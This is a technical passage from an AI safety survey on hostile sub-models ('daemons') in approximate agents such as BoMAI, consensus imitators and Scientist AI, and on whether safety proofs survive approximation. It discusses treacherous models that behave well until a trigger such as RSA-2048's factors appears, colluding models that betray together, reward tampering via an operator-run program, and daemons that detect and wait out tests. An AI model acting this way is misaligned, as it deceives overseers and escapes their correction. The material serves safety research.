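| Memory, $\beta=1/2$ | about 10 | about 100 or more | 1,000,000 |

A memory penalty also limits long deliberation, because a machine with $s$ bits of working memory has only $2^s$ states and must either finish within about $2^s$ steps or repeat itself. At $\beta=1/2$, the memory penalty is therefore roughly as large in bits as the time penalty, or larger. It penalises stored knowledge much more heavily than the time penalty does, which suits BoMAI's purpose.

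Neither time penalty is severe. A daemon that makes a program 10% slower reduces its weight by about 9%, equivalent to adding 0.14 bits of length. If the program containing the daemon is one bit shorter than the daemon-free one, it can run for nearly twice as long and still have more weight. The same penalty is more useful against a simulated civilisation. In the earlier example, the program that simulates another universe had a 30-bit advantage, and it would lose that advantage if it took over a billion times as long as the direct program.

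### What the penalties cost

Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ can learn any probability distribution that a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the record's length. If such a distribution involves no randomness, the predictor's number of errors grows only logarithmically with the record's length. They prove a similar result for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ on sequences without randomness, but could not extend it to random ones.

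These guarantees do not cover a world that takes longer to compute. Suppose the true program's running time doubles with each bit it predicts. Its penalty then grows by one bit per prediction, the same amount a program loses by guessing each bit at random. The true program may therefore never gain much weight, even if its predictions are perfect.

The priors are also slow to compute. The method of Filan and colleagues takes exponential time to approximate $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ arbitrarily well, and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. They also prove that neither prior can be approximated this well in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could closely approximate $S_{Kt}$, one could use it to build a sequence in which every bit is the one the program rates less likely. This sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so the program should make few errors predicting it, but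 it would get every bit wrong. A practical agent would therefore have to approximate the speed prior as well, and the search for a good model would bring back the slack that the penalty was meant to deal with.

The designers could strengthen the time penalty by dividing a program's weight by $t^\gamma$ instead of $t$. If a daemon makes a program 20 bits shorter but 10% slower, the penalty outweighs the shorter description only when $\gamma$ is at least 146. At this $\gamma$, a true model that is 1,000 times slower than a rough one of the same length starts about 1,455 bits behind. If its predictions are better by 0.001 bits per step, it needs about 1.5 million steps to catch up, and the agent may plan with the rough model until then.

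A memory penalty has the same drawback. If the daemon saves 20 bits of description and uses one extra cell, $\beta$ has to be less than about one in a million. A true model that needs 1,000 more cells than a rough one then starts 20,000 bits behind and, at the same rate, takes 20 million steps to overtake it.

In an ordinary neural network, the number of operations does not depend on the parameters, so a time penalty cannot distinguish a harmless network from a daemon of the same size. The designers could instead penalise the network's size or depth, or let it stop early when it has an answer. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* mentions the risk that a size penalty would lead to networks only just large enough to fit their training data, which often do worst on new data. A depth penalty might avoid this, because networks of different depths can perform equally well.

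### Too much computation or too little

Christiano blamed the daemons in Solomonoff's method on too much computation, but Dai blamed evolution's daemons on too little, which makes penalising computation less attractive. In the discussion of *Open question*, Dai asked what the smallest circuit would look like if it had to match humans at spreading their genes in a certain range of environments. Working out how every meal affects the number of one's descendants would take a lot of gates, so the smallest circuit would probably aim directly at tasty food and useful friends. It would keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer helped.

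Christiano agreed, and said that his argument plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. A downstream daemon reasons from its real goal to the conclusion that it should perform well, so building in that conclusion directly can shorten the circuit. An upstream daemon already skips this reasoning because it values the useful subgoal for its own sake. A computation penalty may therefore remove downstream daemons while making upstream ones more likely.

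That could still be a good exchange, since Christiano considers upstream daemons much easier to deal with. But testing would have to cover situations where the subgoal and the intended goal lead to different actions, and the attacks on KataGo show how hard such situations can be to find.

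## Guarantees that tolerate a hostile model among the candidates

A penalty on length, time or memory keeps a daemon out only if the daemon makes a model longer, slower or more memory-intensive. Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that nobody knows how to prove that it does. A short piece of inserted code might be enough to turn any harmless model into a treacherous one. Some designs therefore assume that daemons may be among the candidate models and limit what they can do, mainly by asking a human for help when the candidates disagree.

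### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines a learner that copies a human demonstrator. It receives no reward and makes no plans, so a daemon has no planning step to exploit. Each candidate is a model of the demonstrator that gives the probability of every action after every possible history. The learner's world never restarts, so one mistake may be permanent. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts repeatedly, as if a self-driving car got a new body after each crash.

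At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It weights the models by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

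If $K_h$ is the set of kept models after history $h$, the probability $p$ of choosing action $a$ alone and the probability $\theta$ of asking are

$$p(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in K_h}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a p(a\mid h)$$

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One assigns probability 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and the other assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator then goes left on its own with probability 0.5, goes right on its own with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the second model is correct, the demonstrator answers "left" half the time, so the total probability of left is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

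Suppose that one of the models the imitator keeps contains a daemon and predicts a dangerous action with certainty, while the true model gives that action a chance of one in a million. The lowest probability that any kept model gives the dangerous action is one in a million, and for every other action the lowest is zero, so the imitator almost certainly asks the demonstrator. A model that errs only on a rare trigger would therefore make the imitator ask just when the model errs, and the answer would reduce the model's weight. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, a daemon can stop the imitator from acting alone but cannot make it take an action that the demonstrator would avoid.

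### What the bounds guarantee

The guarantees require the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates, with some prior weight $w$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator then keeps the true model for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, this bound is 99%. Designers have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating $w$.

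The bound on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta(h_{<t})^3\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. Since the sum is finite, questions become rarer, though they may never stop completely. Because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows at least as the fourth power of $1/w$, which Cohen and colleagues count as a weakness. They suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action for a while at the start, which would usually raise the true model's weight quickly.

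A short calculation shows why bad events stay unlikely. When the imitator keeps the true model, its own probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's, and asking adds $\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's. In the example with two models, the factor for left was exactly 1.2. These factors multiply over many steps, so if the probabilities of asking add up to no more than 3, no event can be more than $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely as under the demonstrator. This assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

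The published theorem is weaker because it has to allow for much larger totals. It shows that, over a fixed number of steps, an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does, but the bound shrinks very slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the bound falls below 1% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about $10^{-34{,}000{,}000}$, so in practice the theorem covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause.

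A toy example from the same paper suggests that the algorithm does far better than its bounds. An employee of a travel agency describes suitable restaurants to a booking team using four yes-or-no features. For each of three clients, each feature is "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. Clients quit once the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run and no client quit. It asked for help with roughly 4% of the 12,300 or so steps per run in which clients wanted a recommendation. With a uniform prior, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum cannot exceed the number of steps. None of the candidates was a daemon, so the example does not test the algorithm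 against a hostile model.

### How many questions daemons could force

Michael Cohen presented the work in February 2021 in a forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano's first concern was how many questions the imitator would have to ask. In a simplified version of his example, there are $N$ equally probable models of a demonstrator who never acts at random. One model is correct, and each of the others gets a different single decision wrong. Each error forces a question whose answer rules out only one model, so the imitator has to ask $N-1$ questions. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to $1/w$, and Christiano thought that $w$ for a realistic model of a human was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

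Cohen found this situation implausible at the start of learning, when most wrong models would fail together. He guessed that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would mispredict an ordinary paragraph of text. While this continues, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Eventually only models that predict the demonstrator well remain, and the number of further questions depends on the treacherous models' weight relative to the true one's.

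Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. Suppose the designers know that the true model has a prior weight of at least $w$ and that all malign models together have at most $m$. The algorithm discards every model with weight below $w$. At each step, it adds up the weight of the remaining models that predict each action. If one action leads by more than $m$, or if no remaining model predicts the other, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. A lead of more than $m$ means that the harmless models alone would also favour that action.

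At first each answer removes about half the remaining weight. Once only about $m$ is left, each answer removes at least one model of weight $w$ or more, so the total number of questions is roughly

$$\log_2\frac1m+\frac mw$$

With $m=0.01$ and $w=0.0001$, this is about 107, compared with up to 10,000 in Christiano's example.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for such demonstrators, and expected a total of about $(m/w)^2$ for those who sometimes act at random. But he still thought $m/w$ might be enormous. If the models are a trillion bits long and an honest one is just 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, the ratio could be $2^{100}$.

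Cohen still expected the treacherous model to be the longer one, and Christiano still disagreed, for much the same reasons as in their 2019 discussion of BoMAI. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, designers could use the shortest model that fits and would not need the imitator. Cohen agreed. He thought the shortest model was probably safe, but was working on the problem in case it was not. Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that simulated civilisations lose their advantage in describing where the data come from. Christiano feared that an attacker would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

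Evan Hubinger suggested that daemons might cooperate by predicting perfectly until the true model had been dropped, then all betraying at once. Another commenter worked out a case with ten billion equally probable models and $\alpha=10^{-4}$. The imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so it has probably dropped the true one. If all 10,000 wait until the demonstrator is distracted and then predict the same action, one that kills him, the imitator has no reason to ask him first. Once dead, he can't answer any questions, so the imitator learns to do nothing, which counts as accurate imitation.

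The theorem rules this out by requiring $\alpha$ to be smaller than $w$. With $\alpha=10^{-11}$, the imitator keeps all ten billion models and the true one blocks the attack, but the imitator must run all of them before every action. Christiano expected efficient systems to run a single model most of the time, so the computation needed to run many could make the method uncompetitive. He also asked whether stopping to ask is always safe, since many systems might stop at the same time.

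### Finding the models in practice

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the general method a "consensus algorithm". Demski had heard many people discuss it, usually with much less hope than Cohen. In his version, the designers collect perhaps 100 models from any source and act only where the models agree. If at least one is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, a malign model can only agree with it or block the decision. This condition is easier to meet than having the exact truth among the models. With neural networks, the designers could produce the models by repeating the training 100 times from different starting points.

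Hubinger at first thought that Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. He withdrew this objection and became more enthusiastic about the work after another participant explained that the Bayesian calculation represented the training process, not the trained model. But he still saw no easy way to get several leading models from gradient descent, which resembles a search for the single most probable (MAP) model. He also expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly.

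Such similarity can greatly increase the risk that every network is unsound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten networks has an even chance of being sound. If the chances are independent, all ten are unsound about once in a thousand attempts. If the training method gives all ten the same hidden flaw in one attempt out of ten, the risk is at least 10%, and adding a hundred more networks with the same flaw would not bring it below that. Cohen agreed that real ensembles may share errors and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

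This makes the imitator more sensitive to a poor search than BoMAI is. BoMAI's safety theorem still holds if its search always returns a model whose weight is at least a fixed fraction of the highest. The imitator's search can safely miss any number of daemons, but if it misses every sound model, the models it does find may agree on a harmful action, so approximation does reopen the problem here.

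In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, John Wentworth argued that inner alignment should cover only daemons that exploit an imperfect search. If a hostile model does well even under exact inference, he said, the designers have chosen the wrong prior, data or objective. By that definition, a proof about exact inference does not address inner alignment, so even the title of Cohen's post is open to dispute. Demski replied that somebody has to solve the problem of a malign prior, whatever it is called.

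Kosoy was more hopeful than Hubinger about neural networks. She suggested adding noise to training to get a varied population of networks, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and checking how easily it fits the data. She also proposed training one network on a large number of artificial worlds, with a reward of zero for asking the user and the following reward for a prediction:

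$$1-(1-c)\,\max_i\frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{q_i+\varepsilon}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ is the true probability, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are small constants. With $c=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a perfect prediction scores 0.1. A prediction that assigns probability 0.5 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.01 scores about −22, so the network should ask unless it is confident.

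Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could earn this reward in training and wait for a sign that training was over, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, a large number from a factoring challenge. Kosoy replied that a network cannot tell that training has ended if the real world is a random draw from the same distribution as the artificial ones. Testing the network in $n$ worlds would then reduce the chance of failure to about $1/n$. But as with networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction, the real world may be too improbable under that distribution for such tests to cover.

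Kosoy also pointed out that consensus does not stop non-Cartesian daemons, which do harm just by running. The best remedy she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### Pessimistic planning

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had earlier applied a similar idea to a reinforcement learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of probable world-models and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. It sometimes lets a human mentor act instead.

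A daemon in one of these world-models cannot make a plan look better than a sound model predicts, but it can make any plan look worse. In the water sensor example, a sound model predicts a reward of 9.000 for the safe design and 8.998 for the design that hides a copy of the daemon. If the daemon's model predicts 0 for the safe design and 9 for the other, the lowest predictions are 0 and 8.998, so the agent chooses the design with the hidden copy.

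Still more pessimistic models protect the agent. A large enough set will include one in which an event that has never happened, such as a hidden program leaving the room, ends all future reward. No experience contradicts this model, and it gives the dangerous design a low rating too. Cohen and Hutter prove, under an assumption about the class of models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause unprecedented events of this kind.

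An approximate search could miss those pessimistic models, because they predict past events no better than simpler ones. The agent also has to plan, so a learned planner would bring back the problem of slack. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen said that the agent handles hostile predictive models much as the imitator does, but that he and Hutter had not proved finite error bounds for it.

### Delegation and traps

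Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses traps, mistakes that no later action can repair. If one of two identical doors locks for ever behind anyone who enters, no learner can find out by trial and error which door is safe. Most earlier guarantees assumed either that the world has no traps or that the learner may fall into many of them during training. Kosoy's agent can instead ask an advisor to act for it. She proved a bound on its regret, or lost reward, for finitely many possible worlds, each with finitely many states.

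The theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an unsafe action and takes the best action with some minimum probability. Cohen asked whether the agent's risk has any limit if the advisor falls into a trap one time in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that the original theorem gives no limit in that case, but said that it extends easily to an advisor whose chance of taking an unsafe action is much smaller than the minimum probability of taking the best one. She needs stronger assumptions about the human than Cohen does because her agent aims for nearly the best possible performance, while his only has to match the demonstrator.

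Kosoy's 2018 research agenda has a section on daemons, and in the 2021 discussion she said that the imitator and her delegative agent use exactly the same method, which she calls "confidence thresholds". A daemon's false prediction matters only if the agent acts on it, and the agent asks the advisor first when a plausible hypothesis predicts a trap. As with the imitator, this works only if at least one of the hypotheses the agent considers is sound.

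In a reply to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Kosoy says she works by solving a problem under strong simplifying assumptions and then relaxing them. A natural assumption to relax is that the true world is among the hypotheses, since no computer can hold an exact model of a world that includes the computer itself. Kosoy hopes to replace this assumption using infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open. A practical agent would still have to find suitable partial hypotheses, and in 2021 she said she could only speculate about how neural networks might do so.

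### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that does not act. Their Scientist AI has a world-model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They hope people will use it to speed up science, study how to build more capable systems safely, and block risky actions by other AI systems.

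Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and that Scientist AI should have only intelligence. Its answer to a question must be the best available estimate of a conditional probability, so it cannot choose an answer for its effects. They also expect the system to become safer with more computation, because more training should bring its answers closer to the exact Bayesian ones.

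According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior, perhaps with generative flow networks. Such a network learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given score, so a theory with three times the posterior weight of another should appear three times as often. Designers could then draw many theories and see where they disagree. But training corrects the network only on the theories it has tried, so it may never produce an important one.

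The argument that the system has no freedom applies fully only at the exact optimum. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. The exact Bayesian answer for some action is 1.2%, but the trained network gives 0.9%, so the guardrail lets the action through. As with a model that errs only on a rare trigger, an occasional error like this hardly affects the average error. A daemon inside the network could therefore choose which question to get wrong. More computation should reduce the average error, but that alone does not show that the remaining errors fall on harmless questions.

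A malign prior would be a problem even with exact answers, because more training only brings the network closer to that prior. Averaging can also mask a correct warning. Suppose theories with 99% of the weight give a 0.1% chance of harm, while one with the remaining 1% gives a 90% chance. The average is just under 1%, so the guardrail approves the action. A guardrail that used the highest estimate from any plausible theory would block it, but would also block many harmless actions.

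*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both parts, and argues that checking a Bayesian inference is easier than producing one. An ordinary program could repeat the calculation by Monte Carlo integration, which estimates a total from random samples. This would catch a network that draws the wrong conclusion from a given set of theories, but not a set that lacks a sound theory.

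## How to check whether an approximation keeps a proved safety property

Repeating a network's Bayesian calculation with an ordinary program checks one step of one design. A designer who wants to know whether a whole safety proof survives approximation has to check every step that assumed exactness. One way to organise the work is as follows:

1. Write down the property as a claim about something the approximate agent also has, such as its reward, its world-model or its actions.
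2. Find each line of the proof that relies on exactness.
3. State what the approximation supplies at that line, and measure its error in the quantity that the line uses.
4. Carry the error through to the conclusion. If the change in the conclusion shrinks to zero along with the error, the property varies smoothly and a better approximation preserves more of it. If the conclusion can fail completely however small the error is, the designer needs a different measure of error or a different argument.

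For BoMAI, the first step takes some care because "unambitious" can refer to several claims. Cohen and colleagues call the setup "properly unambitious" because effects on the outside world bring the agent no reward. The agent is unambitious only if its world-model also predicts no reward from those effects. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved causal diagram does not guarantee a well-behaved agent. Designers ultimately care about a third claim, that the agent does not choose actions for their outside effects, and this also depends on the planner. Approximation does not change the setup, but it can change both the world-model and the planner.

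The third step often goes wrong because developers measure a different quantity from the one in the proof. For example, those who train with gradient descent measure an average loss, but BoMAI's safety proof relies on a comparison of posterior weights.

### Reward changes smoothly with model error

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Fix a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the true world $\mu$ and the model $\nu$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in their predictions about an episode under that policy. The episode has $m$ rewards between 0 and 1, so the total reward $R$ is between 0 and $m$. The expected value of such a quantity is the area under the curve that gives, for each $x$, the probability that $R$ exceeds $x$. Therefore

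$$V^\pi_\mu-V^\pi_\nu=\int_0^m\big[P^\pi_\mu(R>x)-P^\pi_\nu(R>x)\big]\,dx\;\le\;m\varepsilon$$

The bracket compares the probabilities of a single event, so it is at most $\varepsilon$, and the interval has length $m$. Swapping $\mu$ and $\nu$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

With 100 rewards per episode and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the model's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most 0.1. If the model is this accurate for both the planned policy and the mentor's, the agent can fall short of the mentor by at most 0.2, the sum of the two maximum errors. If the planner may also miss the best plan by up to 0.05, the bound rises to 0.25. Unlike BoMAI's theorem, which holds only in the limit, this bound applies to any episode in which the designers know $\varepsilon$.

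Results of this type are called simulation lemmas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives one version based on whole episodes, like the bound above, and another that adds up the errors at each step. The second is often more convenient because developers usually train models to predict one step ahead. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most $e$ in total variation at each step, and its reward for every state is correct. The standard bound on the value error is then $e\,m(m-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the episode's length.

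Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on this by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-e)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. This gives the bound

$$m-\frac{1-(1-e)^m}{e}$$

| Error per step, $e$ | Standard bound for $m=100$ | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
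| 0.01 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 80.1 |

The standard bound in the last row is useless, because no episode can have a total reward above 100. The improved bound cannot be lowered without more assumptions, because there is an example that reaches it. In that example, the true world stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model predicts a probability $e$ per step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward.

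Lobel and Parr assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but BoMAI sees less than the complete state, and its world-models may depend on the entire history. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a similar bound for agents that see only part of the state and may use everything they have seen so far.

Designers can also get a bound on $\varepsilon$ from the training loss. By Pinsker's inequality, if the model's expected loss over an episode is $k$ nats above the lowest possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. An excess of 0.001 bits per step is 0.1 bits over 100 steps, or about 0.069 nats. This limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.19 and the value error to about 19 out of 100, so even a loss this close to the minimum may guarantee little. Designers also can't know the lowest possible loss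 unless they know how unpredictable the world is.

All these bounds concern the policy being evaluated. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that separates two sources of error: the model's error on the policy that collected the data, and the difference between that policy and the one being evaluated. If the policy being evaluated takes actions that the data-collecting policy never took, the first may be zero while the second is as large as it can be.

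### Two models that no experience so far can separate

BoMAI's lack of ambition depends on what its model predicts about actions the agent has not taken. Suppose an episode consists of one message followed by a reward of 0 or 1. Message A is a plain report. Message B adds a request that the operator run an attached program at home, and the program would later change the reward stored in the computer's memory. The agent has two models.

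| Model | What it treats as the reward | Chance of reward after A | Chance of reward after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator model | The number the operator enters | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Memory model | The number in memory a year later | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The agent has sent A in all 1,000 episodes so far. Each outcome had the same probability under both models, so their relative weights have not changed. For a policy that always sends A, the distance between the two models is zero, so the value bound correctly implies that the policy has the same value under both.

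An agent that plans with the operator model sends A again, but one that plans with the memory model sends B, because it predicts that a process outside the room will raise its reward. The safety property fails even though the on-policy error was zero. The measured error would still be small if the policy occasionally sent B. If a policy sent B once in 1,000 episodes, the two models' predictions about an episode would differ by 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.0003.

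Once the agent plans with the memory model, it begins to test the false prediction. If B really earns a reward 70% of the time, the first reward of 0 refutes the model, and that reward takes 3.3 episodes on average to appear. By then the operator may already have run the program. If a model predicts too low a reward for an action, the agent avoids that action and may never discover the mistake.

BoMAI's memory penalty is meant to favour the operator model, but a trained network has no such penalty unless its designers add one. The network's predictions about B depend on how it generalises from A, so at this step the designers have to find out which of several equally accurate models their training method tends to produce. They cannot find this out by measuring accuracy on past data.

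A longer period of human control does not remove the difficulty. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen considered letting the mentor choose every action for a fixed number of episodes at the start. In the draft he was defending, this allowed time for the prior to exclude the memory model. But it did not make BoMAI's model accurate about BoMAI's own policy any sooner, because BoMAI starts to act on its own only when the mentor stops. Cohen offered the reassurance that any remaining danger would have to come from a model that was still inaccurate, so the agent, like a self-driving car, could be dangerous only while it was confused.

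### Loosening the definition of benign

A second reason the property does not vary smoothly is that a benign model's rewards must match a suitable real-world feature exactly. A network that predicts the operator's entries with an error of one in a million therefore fails this test, and a context tree can fail it too.

A natural repair is to call a model $\varepsilon$-benign if, under every policy, its rewards are within $\varepsilon$ in total variation of such a feature. If two plans would lead the operator to enter the same numbers with the same probabilities but have different effects outside the room, then under an $\varepsilon$-benign model each plan's value is within $m\varepsilon$ of the same number. The outside effects can therefore change the predicted reward by at most $2m\varepsilon$, a bound that shrinks smoothly with the error.

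Even when the incentive is limited, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the agent's choice between two nearly equal plans, because an exact planner acts on any positive difference. With $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the incentive could be as large as 0.2, a hundred times the difference of 0.002 that made an exact planner prefer the safe water sensor to the one with a hidden daemon. The repaired definition also requires accuracy under every policy, including policies that nobody has tried.

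### Average error and worst-case error

Average error is a good measure if the situations that arise don't depend on where the errors are. Suppose a model rates a million messages correctly except for one, which it overrates by 1. The average error is one in a million, and someone who picked messages at random would rarely pick that one. But a planner that looks for the highest rating may find it on the first attempt. A daemon inside the model could do even more damage, because it could put the error on whichever message served its goal.

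An average does limit the worst error, but only if the data cover every case. If each message makes up at least a fraction $c$ of the test data, then

$$\text{worst error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average error}}{c}$$

With a million equally common messages, keeping the worst error below 0.01 requires an average error below $10^{-8}$. For answers with 100 places where either of two words would do, $c$ is at most $2^{-100}$, so the average error would have to be below about $8\times10^{-33}$, which no feasible test could confirm.

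Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the same problem in reward functions learned from data. They prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that any fixed level of test error still allows a policy with high regret. The inequality above suggests how both can be true. For a given $c$, a small enough average limits the worst case, but no single average is small enough for every $c$. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training keeps the new policy close to an earlier one, a common precaution in training language models on human feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that more computation for planning can amplify a small ambiguity in instructions.

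Worst-case bounds avoid this problem but are hard to meet. A model that is excellent at designing sensors may be very bad at predicting how the operator would react to a poem in an invented language. Its worst-case error is then close to the maximum, although no plan of interest depends on that prediction. If the designers insisted on a small worst-case error, they would have to reject the model or spend most of its training on irrelevant cases.

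Better mathematics will not remove much of this difficulty. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that improvements must come from changing what the model learns to minimise, and proposes a minimax objective. This concentrates training on the cases where the model does worst, but finding those cases requires a search, which in a large space will also be approximate.

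A compromise is to bound the error only over plans the planner could choose. This requires a known restriction on the planner, such as a fixed list of permitted answers. Without such a restriction, the agent can ask a human before acting on an uncertain prediction, as the deferring agents do, though this means asking more questions.

### What each check could show about a daemon

A proof is the only check that could exclude every daemon at once, because a bound that holds for any pattern of errors also holds for a pattern chosen by a daemon. The result for a search that always comes within a fixed fraction of the best model is such a bound, but practical training does not meet its condition. Researchers have also begun to prove results about other safety properties. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers accepted for the AAAI conference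 in January 2026. One proves lower limits on the difficulty of alignment that hold even in the best case, and the other gives formal guarantees for corrigibility, roughly the property of not resisting correction. Such a theorem applies to a trained network only if the network meets its conditions, and one that contains a daemon may fail to meet them without anyone noticing.

Adversarial testing searches for situations in which the system fails. One confirmed failure disproves a safety claim, but an unsuccessful search gives little evidence about situations it did not cover. The 2025 work on minimax regret, for example, involves training an agent on the levels where it does worst. A search for such levels would probably miss a daemon that gives up very little reward, or one that can recognise a test and wait until it is over.

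A world-model is useful to testers because they can query it about an action without taking the action. In the example with two messages, a tester could compare the model's predicted reward after B with the reward the operator says he would enter. The memory model's prediction of 1.0 would look suspicious next to the operator's 0.7. The tester still has to think of checking B. Cohen said he could not think of a world-model that was both likely to be selected and dangerous before BoMAI's predictions became accurate, but he gave this little weight because he had needed months to notice the memory model.

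Inspecting a network's internals could in principle reveal a daemon before it does anything. It might distinguish a model that predicts the operator's entry from one that predicts the later contents of memory, even if both have made identical predictions so far. In the best recent example, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced much of the Sokoban network's planning algorithm, but not all of it. To show that a network has no daemon, researchers would have to account for every part that could affect its choices, and they are far from being able to do this for large networks.

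The last check is to compare the approximation with an exact calculation on a problem small enough to allow one. Researchers can then try every action in a simulator and see the approximation's errors about untested actions. The most direct example concerns MuZero, a game-playing program that uses tree search with a learned world-model. This model predicts only the rewards, values and likely moves that the search needs, and does not reconstruct what the agent will see.

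He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so they could run any sequence of actions in the real environment and compare the total reward with the model's prediction. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate as the policies differed more from the one that had collected the data. This limited how much planning could improve the agent's behaviour.

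MuZero partly avoids the problem because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Using a policy network this way in BoMAI would make the planner less likely to exploit a mistake in the model about an untried action, but it would also give more influence to a trained component that might contain a daemon.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, reports a more encouraging result. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches up to a hundred times as long as those used in training. But this result concerns average playing strength, and the defeats of KataGo show that a very strong program can still make large errors in positions an opponent selects.

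Small problems are a weak test for daemons, because a network trained on one may have neither the capacity nor any reason to develop a daemon. They are better suited to testing how a training method generalises. Researchers could build a toy version of BoMAI's room in which a program may overwrite the stored reward after an episode, train a network on episodes without tampering, and test what it predicts for an action that would lead to tampering. They could then compare its predictions with an exact Bayesian calculation over a small class of models. If the network often predicted the reward stored after tampering, the designers would know that their training method is not an adequate substitute for BoMAI's prior. A good result would be weaker evidence, because a larger network might generalise differently.

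### The procedure applied to BoMAI

Suppose designers build BoMAI with a neural network as its world-model and tree search as its planner. For each exact step, the table lists the effect on reward and the effect on ambition separately. In the reward column, $\varepsilon$ is the model's error over an episode under both the planned policy and the mentor's policy.

| Exact step | Replacement | Error to measure | Reward compared with the mentor's | Lack of outside ambition |
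|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true world is among the models | A network of limited size | Distance between the best available network and the true world | Falls by at most $2m\varepsilon$ | The theorem no longer applies, and the definition of benign needs loosening |
| BoMAI selects the most probable model | Gradient descent | Posterior weight as a fraction of the highest | The same limit of $2m\varepsilon$, however training found the model | Survives if the fraction stays above a fixed level, which training does not guarantee |
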